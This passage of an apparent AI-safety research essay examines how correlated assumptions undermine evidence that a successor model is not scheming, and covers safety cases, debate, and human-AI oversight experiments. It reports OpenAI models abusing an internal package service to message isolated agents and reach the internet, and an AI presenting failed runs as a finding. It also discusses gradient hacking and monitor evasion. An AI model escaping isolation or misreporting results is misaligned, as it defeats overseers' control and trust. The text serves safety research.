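Their example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a language model behaves like one of the characters it has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading. This shared uncertainty is called correlated uncertainty.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Before any studies, the developer thinks the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study is a test that a non-scheming successor passes 90% of the time and a scheming one passes 30% of the time. The successor passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the calculation is:

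```
all ten pass, if not scheming:   0.9^10 = 0.349
all ten pass, if scheming:       0.3^10 = 0.0000059

chance of scheming = 0.0000059 / (0.0000059 + 0.349) = about 0.002%
```

Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption, such as that the successor can't tell when someone is testing it, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming successor behaves well in every test and passes 90% of the time, as a non-scheming one would.

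```
all ten pass, if not scheming:   0.9^10                      = 0.349
all ten pass, if scheming:       0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 = 0.0349

chance of scheming = 0.0349 / (0.0349 + 0.349) = about 9%
```

The risk is several thousand times higher, although no study reported anything false. The 10% doubt may even appear in all ten papers. An assessor who includes it each time but treats it as ten separate doubts gets a risk of about 0.01%.

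| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

More studies of this kind can't push the risk below one in 11. After a long run of passes, the only plausible explanations left are that the successor isn't scheming, or that it is scheming and the assumption is false. Both predict the same results, so the second remains a tenth as likely as the first, as it was at the start.

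The run of passes also raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 18%, because useless tests are more likely than useful ones to give only good results.

The developer would do better to investigate the assumption. If that work cut the chance that the assumption is false to 1%, the risk of scheming would fall to about 1%. Having five of the ten studies rely on a different, unrelated assumption would help almost as much, even if that assumption had its own 10% chance of being false. The risk would then be about 1.1%, far lower than a million studies that all relied on the original assumption could achieve.

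### Where shared doubts come from

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared errors. The AI agents that do the research share weights, training data and design, and any trained against the same reward model all learned its biases. Human reviewers also have biases in common, so five of them may overlook the same gap. Finally, different pieces of research rely on the same methods, assumptions and concepts, whoever carries them out.

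Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others are unknown, and comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a third says whether the coins match. Knowing one of these results doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two tells you the third. Studies can depend on one another in the same way, so finding these links may require checking larger groups. Ten studies form 1,013 groups of two or more, of which 45 are pairs.

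The links can also change suddenly. Researchers may have assumed that the successor can't manipulate its own training (gradient hacking). If the successor learns how, every paper that relied on this assumption fails at once. Similarly, banks used data from years when house prices mostly rose to estimate how often mortgages would default together, and those estimates failed in 2008 when prices fell across the US.

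*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces this problem back to Winkler's 1981 statistical work on combining the opinions of experts who draw on the same information. Clemen and Winkler later found that two experts with the same source add little to what one provides. They also treated the dependence between experts as a separate input, which can't be worked out from each expert's reliability. AI makes the problem larger because a system can easily produce thousands of reports from one source, each worded differently.

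A standard formula gives a sense of how little the extra reports may be worth. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* concerns the multiplication of reports in general, while *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, applies the formula to a model that writes a skill, invents the examples and then judges them itself:

```
effective number of reports = n / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)
```

Here *n* is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.2, ten reports are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about five. The formula is only an illustration, and *SCAFFOLD* warns against applying it directly when the correlation is unknown, as it usually is with a successor.

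Correlation most weakens unanimous verdicts, which a developer would find most reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one in 20 million questions. This rises to about one in 2,000 when the simulation's underlying scores have a correlation of 0.2, and about one in 67 when the correlation is 0.5.

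### Why AI research could make this worse

Human scientists share assumptions too, but rival groups with different training often make different mistakes and point out each other's. A thousand copies of one model vary less than a thousand scientists. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the amount of research to grow enormously. With 10,000 studies, an assessor has about 50 million pairs of studies to consider, and reviewers who are short of time will miss more.

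AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't know to look for. Models can recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so if one model writes a test, another might recognise it as a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check. Agents may later invent the measures that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that uses it. Some solutions might even depend on concepts that people can't understand, and then nobody could find the assumption that the studies share.

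A sensible developer would respond by trusting AI-written studies less. That helps, but discounting each study separately isn't enough. Suppose the developer decides that a pass is only 1.5 times as likely from a non-scheming successor as from a scheming one, instead of three times as likely. Ten passes then leave a 1.7% risk, which is more cautious than 0.002% but still too low if the true figure is 9%. Another ten passes bring it down to 0.03%. Agents can easily produce enough studies to overcome any fixed discount on each one, so the discount has to apply to the whole body of work.

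*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems built from several AI agents, points out that a calculation that assumes independence returns a reassuring number even when the assumption is false, with no sign of the error. It adds that a certificate covers only the model versions that were measured and doesn't carry over to an upgraded model. A successor is an upgraded model, so developers need a separate argument before they can treat evidence about Agent N as evidence about Agent N+1.

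### What checking each part leaves out

Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, where the conclusion must be true if every step is true. Putting the parts back together is then trivial. For example, a conference schedule has no conflicts if it meets each requirement on the list, however those requirements relate to one another.

In an overall safety assessment, by contrast, each part returns a probability, such as the chance that the successor answers a certain type of question honestly, given one study. Suppose four lines of evidence support the successor, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. All four mislead the developer in one case in 625 if they fail independently, but in one case in five if they always fail together. Someone who checked each line separately and got every 20% exactly right still couldn't tell which is true, because none of the parts shows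 whether the lines fail together.

This is why Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods of scalable oversight are not suited to the final verdict. In amplification, the person at the top sees the answers but not how the assistants reached them, so two answers with a common source look like two independent opinions. Prover-estimator debate works with probabilities, but it doesn't check whether the supports for a claim are independent.

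A developer could use debate to look for dependence between studies, by rewarding one AI for finding assumptions that several of them share. This seems worth trying, since one good example is enough to show that a verdict is overconfident. But two debaters built from the same model may both make the same assumption, and then neither will mention it.

### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already combine evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A safety case is also a decomposition, since it splits a top claim into subclaims and keeps splitting them until each one rests on evidence.

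In the debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that an AI doing research inside a company won't cause unacceptable harm. It rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
- The AI can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

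If all four are true, the top claim follows, so the split needs no further defence. Most splits need a further claim to justify them, which Buhl and colleagues call a side-claim. For instance, they divide the ways the AI could do harm into producing false research, hiding malicious code in its output and escaping from the data centre. Showing that the AI can do none of these proves little if there is a fourth way. The side-claim is that the list is complete, and the evidence for it would come from experts who have tried to think of other threats. Ought's judges had the same difficulty when an argument about a film review left out evidence.

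A safety case can also replace a claim with an easier one to support. For example, "the successor is honest" could become "the successor is honest in these tests". This replacement also needs a side-claim explaining why the easier claim captures what matters.

The system in the sketch has two copies of the AI, one that advises researchers but can't run code and one that runs experiments in an isolated data centre. Each copy needs its own safety argument. The copies could still be unsafe together, for example if they secretly coordinate, so the developer also needs to argue that using both adds no risk.

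Side-claims establish that the parts are sufficient, but not that doubts about one part are independent of doubts about the others. In the sketch, some doubts affect several branches. For example, to support the first claim, the developer needs evidence that the AI isn't holding back in training, but this evidence is much less useful if the training rewards the wrong answers, which the second claim covers. Gradient hacking would also undermine two pieces of evidence for the first claim.

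The same issue affects the sketch's method for checking the AI's research papers. Each paper goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes them all. If a flaw has a 20% chance of surviving each debate, it has about a one in ten million chance of surviving ten independent debates. If the same model and the same kind of judge take part in all ten, the flaw might survive them all nearly 20% of the time.

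For simplicity, Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but they say a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. When all the claims must be true, dependence between them may not matter much. If each of the four main claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, however they are linked. Dependence matters far more when several arguments back one another up, as in the example where the risk could be one in 625 or one in five. Buhl and colleagues hope that a developer could build a decent case by combining independent arguments that are each flawed. This approach relies on the arguments being independent, which is also the hardest part to show.

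### Safety cases at OpenAI

Buhl and colleagues report that several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

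OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the protections the company uses from training to public release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

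OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, limits on what it can reach, systems that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm or at least reduce it. Shared weaknesses matter most in this kind of arrangement, and 日本時事新聞 describes an example. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models found a way to write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They also reached the internet through the same service, so one weak point defeated two barriers. After a different leak in September, OpenAI added blocks at two layers that work independently of each other.

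These barriers are easier to assess than evidence about alignment. Engineers can trace which services two barriers share, but nobody can trace every idea that two studies of a successor share. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break through the barriers.

### Mapping the shared doubts

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian networks, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed for safety cases in 2020. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows for what influences what. Each node comes with a table of probabilities. The worked example would look like this:

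```
Is the successor scheming? -----+
                                +---> results of studies 1 to 10
Does the assumption hold? ------+
```

| | Assumption holds | Assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Not scheming | Passes 90% of the time | Passes 90% of the time |
| Scheming | Passes 30% of the time | Passes 90% of the time |

If the diagram includes the assumption, a computer gets 9% automatically. But somebody has to know about the assumption to include it. A missing arrow may mean that two studies are independent, or just that nobody noticed the connection. Large networks also need many judgements. A result that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a table with 1,024 probabilities, unless researchers simplify it.

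The developer could add a node for "some shared assumption that nobody has thought of". That is more honest, but the verdict then depends almost entirely on a guess and hardly at all on the ten studies. In the worked example, a 10% chance that such an assumption is false gives a 9% risk of scheming, a 1% chance gives a 1% risk, and a 0.1% chance gives a 0.1% risk.

Another idea is to limit how much confidence each type of evidence can support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out such a ceiling for benchmarks that find no problem. If every type of evidence had a ceiling, people could reject a safety case that claimed more confidence than its evidence allowed. In the worked example, the ceiling is about 91% confidence that the successor isn't scheming. But the paper covers only one type of evidence and doesn't explain how to combine ceilings, so it leaves the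 problem of dependence unsolved.

Researchers could also train and test AI agents on combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents predict sets of linked events, then using the results to check whether they allowed for the links. For example, a forecaster who predicts elections in 50 districts should know that one polling error could skew all 50 predictions. This would catch agents that ignore dependence altogether. It would be weaker evidence of how well they judge a successor, because forecasters can learn from hundreds of past elections how such errors spread, and there is no similar record of successors that turned out to be scheming.

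Another proposal is to have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team try to find them with AI help. The exercise would show which errors reviewers miss. But the first team can hide only errors that it or its agent can think of, and the most dangerous shared assumption is one that both teams believe.

### Having less to combine

People have fewer connections to understand when an assessment relies on fewer results. A developer could ask an agent to pick the 20 most important papers out of 10,000. People could then read them all closely and look for shared assumptions. But they would have to trust the agent to choose the evidence well, instead of trusting it to combine the evidence well. If the agent underestimates a type of risk, it will leave out the papers about that risk.

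Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, which they call compactification. An agent designs a few new studies that capture as much as possible of what the whole collection found, instead of choosing existing papers. A separate agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers can score the first agent on how accurate these predictions are and train it to raise that score.

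This could let human reviewers spend a week on each new study instead of ten minutes, and keep up with what the agents have learned. The score is also easy to calculate, even though the original research may be hard to judge.

But the score measures agreement with the original collection, not whether the collection was right. If all 10,000 papers rest on a false assumption, the best condensed version will lead the second agent to the same false conclusions. The condensed version might not mention the assumption. If both agents come from the same model, the second can fill in what the first left out, and its prediction will still score well. A human reviewer would then see five clear studies without the assumption they all depend on. Using a different model as the reader would help, provided it doesn't share the assumption.

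The extreme version of this approach is a single experiment that clearly proves or disproves that Agent N+1 is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the difficulty of combining evidence depends on how much of it there is. If such an experiment existed, the problem would be small, because there would be little need to combine 10,000 weaker studies that are connected in complicated ways.

It is easier to imagine an experiment that shows the successor is scheming than one that shows it is not. Catching it in a secret plan to disable its monitoring would be close to proof. If the experiment finds no such plan, there may be none, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The developer needs to establish that there is no plan, and the most direct test is too dangerous to run.

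An experiment can be decisive only if its assumptions are also certain to hold. Suppose every non-scheming successor passes an experiment and every scheming one fails, as long as the experiment measures what its designers think it measures. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and a scheming successor would then pass too, a pass still leaves a 1 in 11 chance that the successor is scheming, which is the same 9% risk that remained after ten ordinary studies.

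## Whether the hardest judgements become easier when they are split

A mistake in any of four judgements on the example tree can undo correct work everywhere else:

- Does a test measure what people care about? A model that answers 500 trivia questions honestly may still lie about its own mistakes.
- How relevant is an experiment on a weaker model? Researchers may cure a small model of deception with a method that does nothing for the successor.
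- Which research direction deserves the effort? A team that spends a year on the wrong kind of test has less time for the right one.
- Does the list of subtasks cover everything that "aligned" requires?

Bowkis and colleagues say that choosing research directions is hard to supervise, partly because it includes judging whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Choosing directions is therefore partly a question of completeness too.

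### The list that has to be complete

Suppose a developer replaces the question "Is the successor aligned?" with twelve smaller ones. This helps only if a successor that passes all twelve would be aligned. Confirming that is also a hard judgement, because somebody has to compare the twelve with everything that "aligned" requires. Anyone who could state all of those requirements would already have a criterion for answering the original question.

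Some lists are complete by logic. For example, a tester can divide the successor's conversations into those in English and those in other languages, but judging the English conversations is about as hard as judging all of them. A developer can also complete any list by adding the leaf "and the successor does nothing else that people would object to", but that leaf is very nearly the original question.

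The lists whose items are easy to check, such as the ten failures that automated researchers worked on at Anthropic, are not known to be complete. People are also bad at noticing gaps. Judges in Ought's experiments mostly overlooked missing evidence in arguments of about four steps, and a safety argument might have thousands.

### Looking for what the list leaves out

The developer could also split the search for gaps. One reviewer could look for missing behaviours, another for missing situations, and a third for missing ways that training could go wrong. But somebody would still have to decide whether these three categories cover every kind of gap. Splitting that decision would produce another list that somebody has to check for completeness.

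This regress doesn't necessarily defeat the approach. If each round of review finds half of what is missing, five rounds reduce 100 omissions to about three. But more rounds don't help with omissions that no reviewer would recognise. If ten of the 100 are like that, five rounds leave about 13 and fifty rounds still leave ten. At some point a person also has to decide that the list is good enough, which is a judgement about the whole.

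Rival AIs could search for behaviour missing from the list. The developer would reward one AI for naming an omission and another for showing that the list already covers it. The first AI might point out that the list includes lying to users but not lying to other AI agents. A person can confirm that in a minute, so people can check each proposed omission reliably on its own.

It is harder to know what to conclude when the critics run out of suggestions. A method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake also works for omissions. Suppose one critic finds 20 omissions and another finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second critic found 60% of the first one's omissions, so its 15 are probably about 60% of all the omissions, which puts the total at about 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain.

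The estimate relies on the critics searching independently. If both are copies of one model, the second may find 15 omissions that are all among the 20 the first found. The same calculation then gives a total of 20, which implies that none remain to be found, however many omissions both copies missed.

A developer could test the critics by deleting a known failure, such as sycophancy, from the list and seeing whether they add it back. This would expose a bad critic, but a good result would be less informative, because the models' training data includes a great deal about sycophancy and nothing about failures that nobody has discovered.

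The remaining option is to accept that the list is incomplete. Restaurant inspectors, for example, check for known hazards and add to their list when people fall ill from something else. This is sensible when the damage is limited and someone can trace its cause, so it suits a successor with little access to the outside world much better than one that helps to train its own replacement. An incomplete list is also enough to reject a successor, since that takes only one confirmed failure.

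### When the parts are still fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues don't expect any method to remove all the fuzzy judgements. They point out that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Their own, weaker condition is that people find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the main task.

Take the question of how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to the successor. A researcher could split it as follows:

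- Did the two models go through similar training?
- Does the small model misbehave in the situations where people fear that the successor will?
- Did the misbehaviour survive further training?
- Given the answers, how much should the experiment change anyone's opinion of the successor?

People can answer the question about further training by looking at the results. Comparing the training of the two models takes more judgement, but two experts who disagreed would at least know what they were disagreeing about. The last question is still vague. It may be easier than the original, because the person answering it has the relevant facts, or it may be nearly as hard.

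Easier parts don't guarantee a better verdict. Suppose people judge the whole question correctly 60% of the time, and a split replaces it with several parts that must all be right. If mistakes are independent, each part has to be this reliable just to match the 60%:

| Number of parts | Accuracy needed on each part |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 97% |

A hard judgement might be split into five much easier parts, each of which people judge correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. If all five parts must be right for the whole to be right, the chance of that is only 44%. If the parts are separate lines of evidence for one conclusion and the majority decides, the verdict is right 97% of the time. So whether a split helps depends on how the parts combine as well as on how easy they are.

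Nobody knows whether alignment research meets even the weaker condition, because testing it requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers would have to compare how often people are right about the whole with how often they are right about the parts. They can't do that for a question such as how much an experiment reveals about a successor that doesn't exist yet. They could measure how often experts agree, but on a hard-to-supervise task the experts may agree on the wrong answer. Splitting the question could also raise agreement without raising accuracy, for example if everyone follows the same mistaken steps.

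### Knowledge without steps

Splitting a judgement also assumes that there are steps to check. In the 2020 essay *Inaccessible information*, Christiano described a kind of knowledge that may have no such steps. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The developer can compare each prediction with what she says, so the predictions can become very good. The model may have built a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts to make them. But the developer can't check the model's answer to "What is Alice thinking?", and so can't directly train it to give a true one. Christiano calls such information inaccessible.

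If a model reached a conclusion through a long series of reasoning steps, people could in principle divide up the steps and check each one. But training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and this doesn't have to produce reasoning in steps. The model's judgement may be more like a wine taster's than a calculation. AlphaGo played a surprising move that was strong, even though expert players couldn't see why at the time.

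This limits what a tree of people can do, however large it is. The tree can work out what follows from steps people understand, but the model it is judging may also use patterns absorbed from more text than anyone could read. An AI free to act on everything it has learned could then outperform one that acts only on reasons people can follow, and developers would be tempted to use the stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues raise the related possibility that some future alignment methods will depend on rules of thumb that AI systems learned from vast amounts of data and that people can't evaluate.

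The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge left open how to make a model report such things honestly. Later researchers have had some success with knowledge that people can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues searched the internal activity of language models for a pattern that, like truth, had opposite values for a statement and its negation. Their method used no answer key, and its answers were on average four percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when asked.

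But other things besides truth behave this way. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added one of two random words to each text. The method then often detected which word they had added instead of the answer to the question.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues got better results when their detectors had some correct answers to learn from. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Simple detectors that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer. The best detector closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful conditions, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from.

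That is good evidence that a model can contain knowledge that its output doesn't show, and that people can sometimes extract it. But the researchers could tell that the detector still worked on the harder questions because they knew the answers. With inaccessible information, they couldn't distinguish a detector that tracks the model's knowledge from one that tracks what a person would believe.

### How well people and models judge research

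Evidence on choosing research directions comes mainly from TASTE, the test in which AI safety researchers compared proposals for experiments. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which people should find it easiest to agree. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion, and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues used that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

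Other researchers' scores matched these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues also got 83% using a more common method, which they could apply to only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at working as agents.

The models did poorly partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered the question it was responding to, which judges were told not to do. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. With only 92 pairs, though, the margin of error for each model's accuracy is about ten points either way.

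Both scores could probably be higher. A commenter on LessWrong calculated that researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and thought this too little for a considered opinion from either people or models. The answers also reflect what researchers preferred, which may differ from what the experiments would have shown. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, used how quickly papers gained citations as its answer key. Models did badly on that too, but its creators suspected that citations were a poor measure of good research.

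The discussions in the TASTE study give some idea of what splitting might fix. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share | Would smaller questions help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Probably |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Probably |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Probably |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Yes, if somebody asks about it |
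| They expected different experimental results or AI behaviour | 23% | It would show where they differ |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | It would show where they differ |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

So asking smaller questions might remove over a third of the disagreements, and most of these come from ordinary misunderstandings. Another 44% are about what will happen or what matters most. Splitting a question like this would help two researchers find exactly where they disagree, but someone would still have to settle the disagreement.

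Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. In these tasks, the researcher can see from a score whether an experiment has helped, as Anthropic's automated researchers could.

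Tests on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fall between these two. Staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

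In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra misjudged what a test measured. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the 22% figure. In a study of a successor, the same mistake could make a faulty test look like evidence of good behaviour.

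A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

All these tests involve a whole judgement or a whole piece of work. They show that the hardest leaves of the tree are hard for both people and models, but they can't show that splitting would fail, because nobody split the tasks. The TASTE data could be an easy place to start. The researchers scored each proposal's goals and experimental approach separately, and also gave the overall score that the benchmark uses. If they agreed more about the two parts than about the whole, that would be a little evidence for the weaker condition.

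### Testing a split where somebody knows the answer

A direct test needs questions that are hard for the people being tested but have answers the researchers can trust. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions. One is work that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't. The other is finished research that is too recent for the AI models to have learned about, so a team of people and models has to reach the established conclusions itself.

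For example, researchers could collect 200 medical studies that specialists have assessed, half of which have a serious flaw. Some non-experts would judge each study as a whole, and others would judge it in parts. Everyone would get the same total time and the same AI help, because a difference in either could also explain a better result. The most informative studies would be those that mislead most non-experts in the same way, because they most closely resemble tasks that are hard to supervise.

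The researchers would also need to vary who splits the judgement into questions. If a specialist does it, the non-experts may succeed only because the specialist knew which questions to ask, and no specialist knows that for a successor AI. A fairer test would have non-experts or an AI write the list of questions, then have specialists count the questions that were left out. This would measure how complete the list is. In most experiments on splitting, researchers assume the list is complete.

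A model tested on finished research may repeat a conclusion it has read. In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one researcher suggests checking for this by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking for everything it can recall. A model whose training ended before the paper appeared provides a baseline, because anything it gets right must be a guess.

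Ought's film-review experiment was a small test of this kind, though it couldn't show a clear benefit from going deeper. The largest recent test is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026). It collected answers from 416 people, recruited online, to 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The questions had reliable answers, and both people and models often got them wrong.

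In one condition, Google's model Gemini divided each question into subtasks and explained why each mattered. It answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest for the person. Then it either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review. The researchers took the most common answer from three people.

Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the average hides a more worrying change. These are the approximate results for every 1,000 questions:

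| | Questions | People right without help | People right with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini right on its own | 635 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong on its own | 365 | 132 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With the subtasks, people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right, but their accuracy on the 365 answers it got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. Human oversight is meant to catch Gemini's errors, and a developer who already has its answers gains little from people who repeat them.

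The researchers warn that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect, so this doesn't show that splitting caused the damage. Another group saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with no subtasks, and their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. That drop was about the same as the one with subtasks, so the more likely cause is that people saw a model's answers before forming their own.

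The subtasks also left people little to judge. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions, so most people were reviewing a finished argument in pieces. The paper suggests asking people for their own judgement first, or showing them evidence without the model's verdict, which worked better in an earlier study of fact-checking.

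With either change, Gemini would still have chosen the subtasks. If it got a question wrong because it overlooked something, it probably left the same thing out of the subtasks. A person could then complete every subtask correctly, without seeing any of Gemini's answers, and still approve the wrong conclusion.
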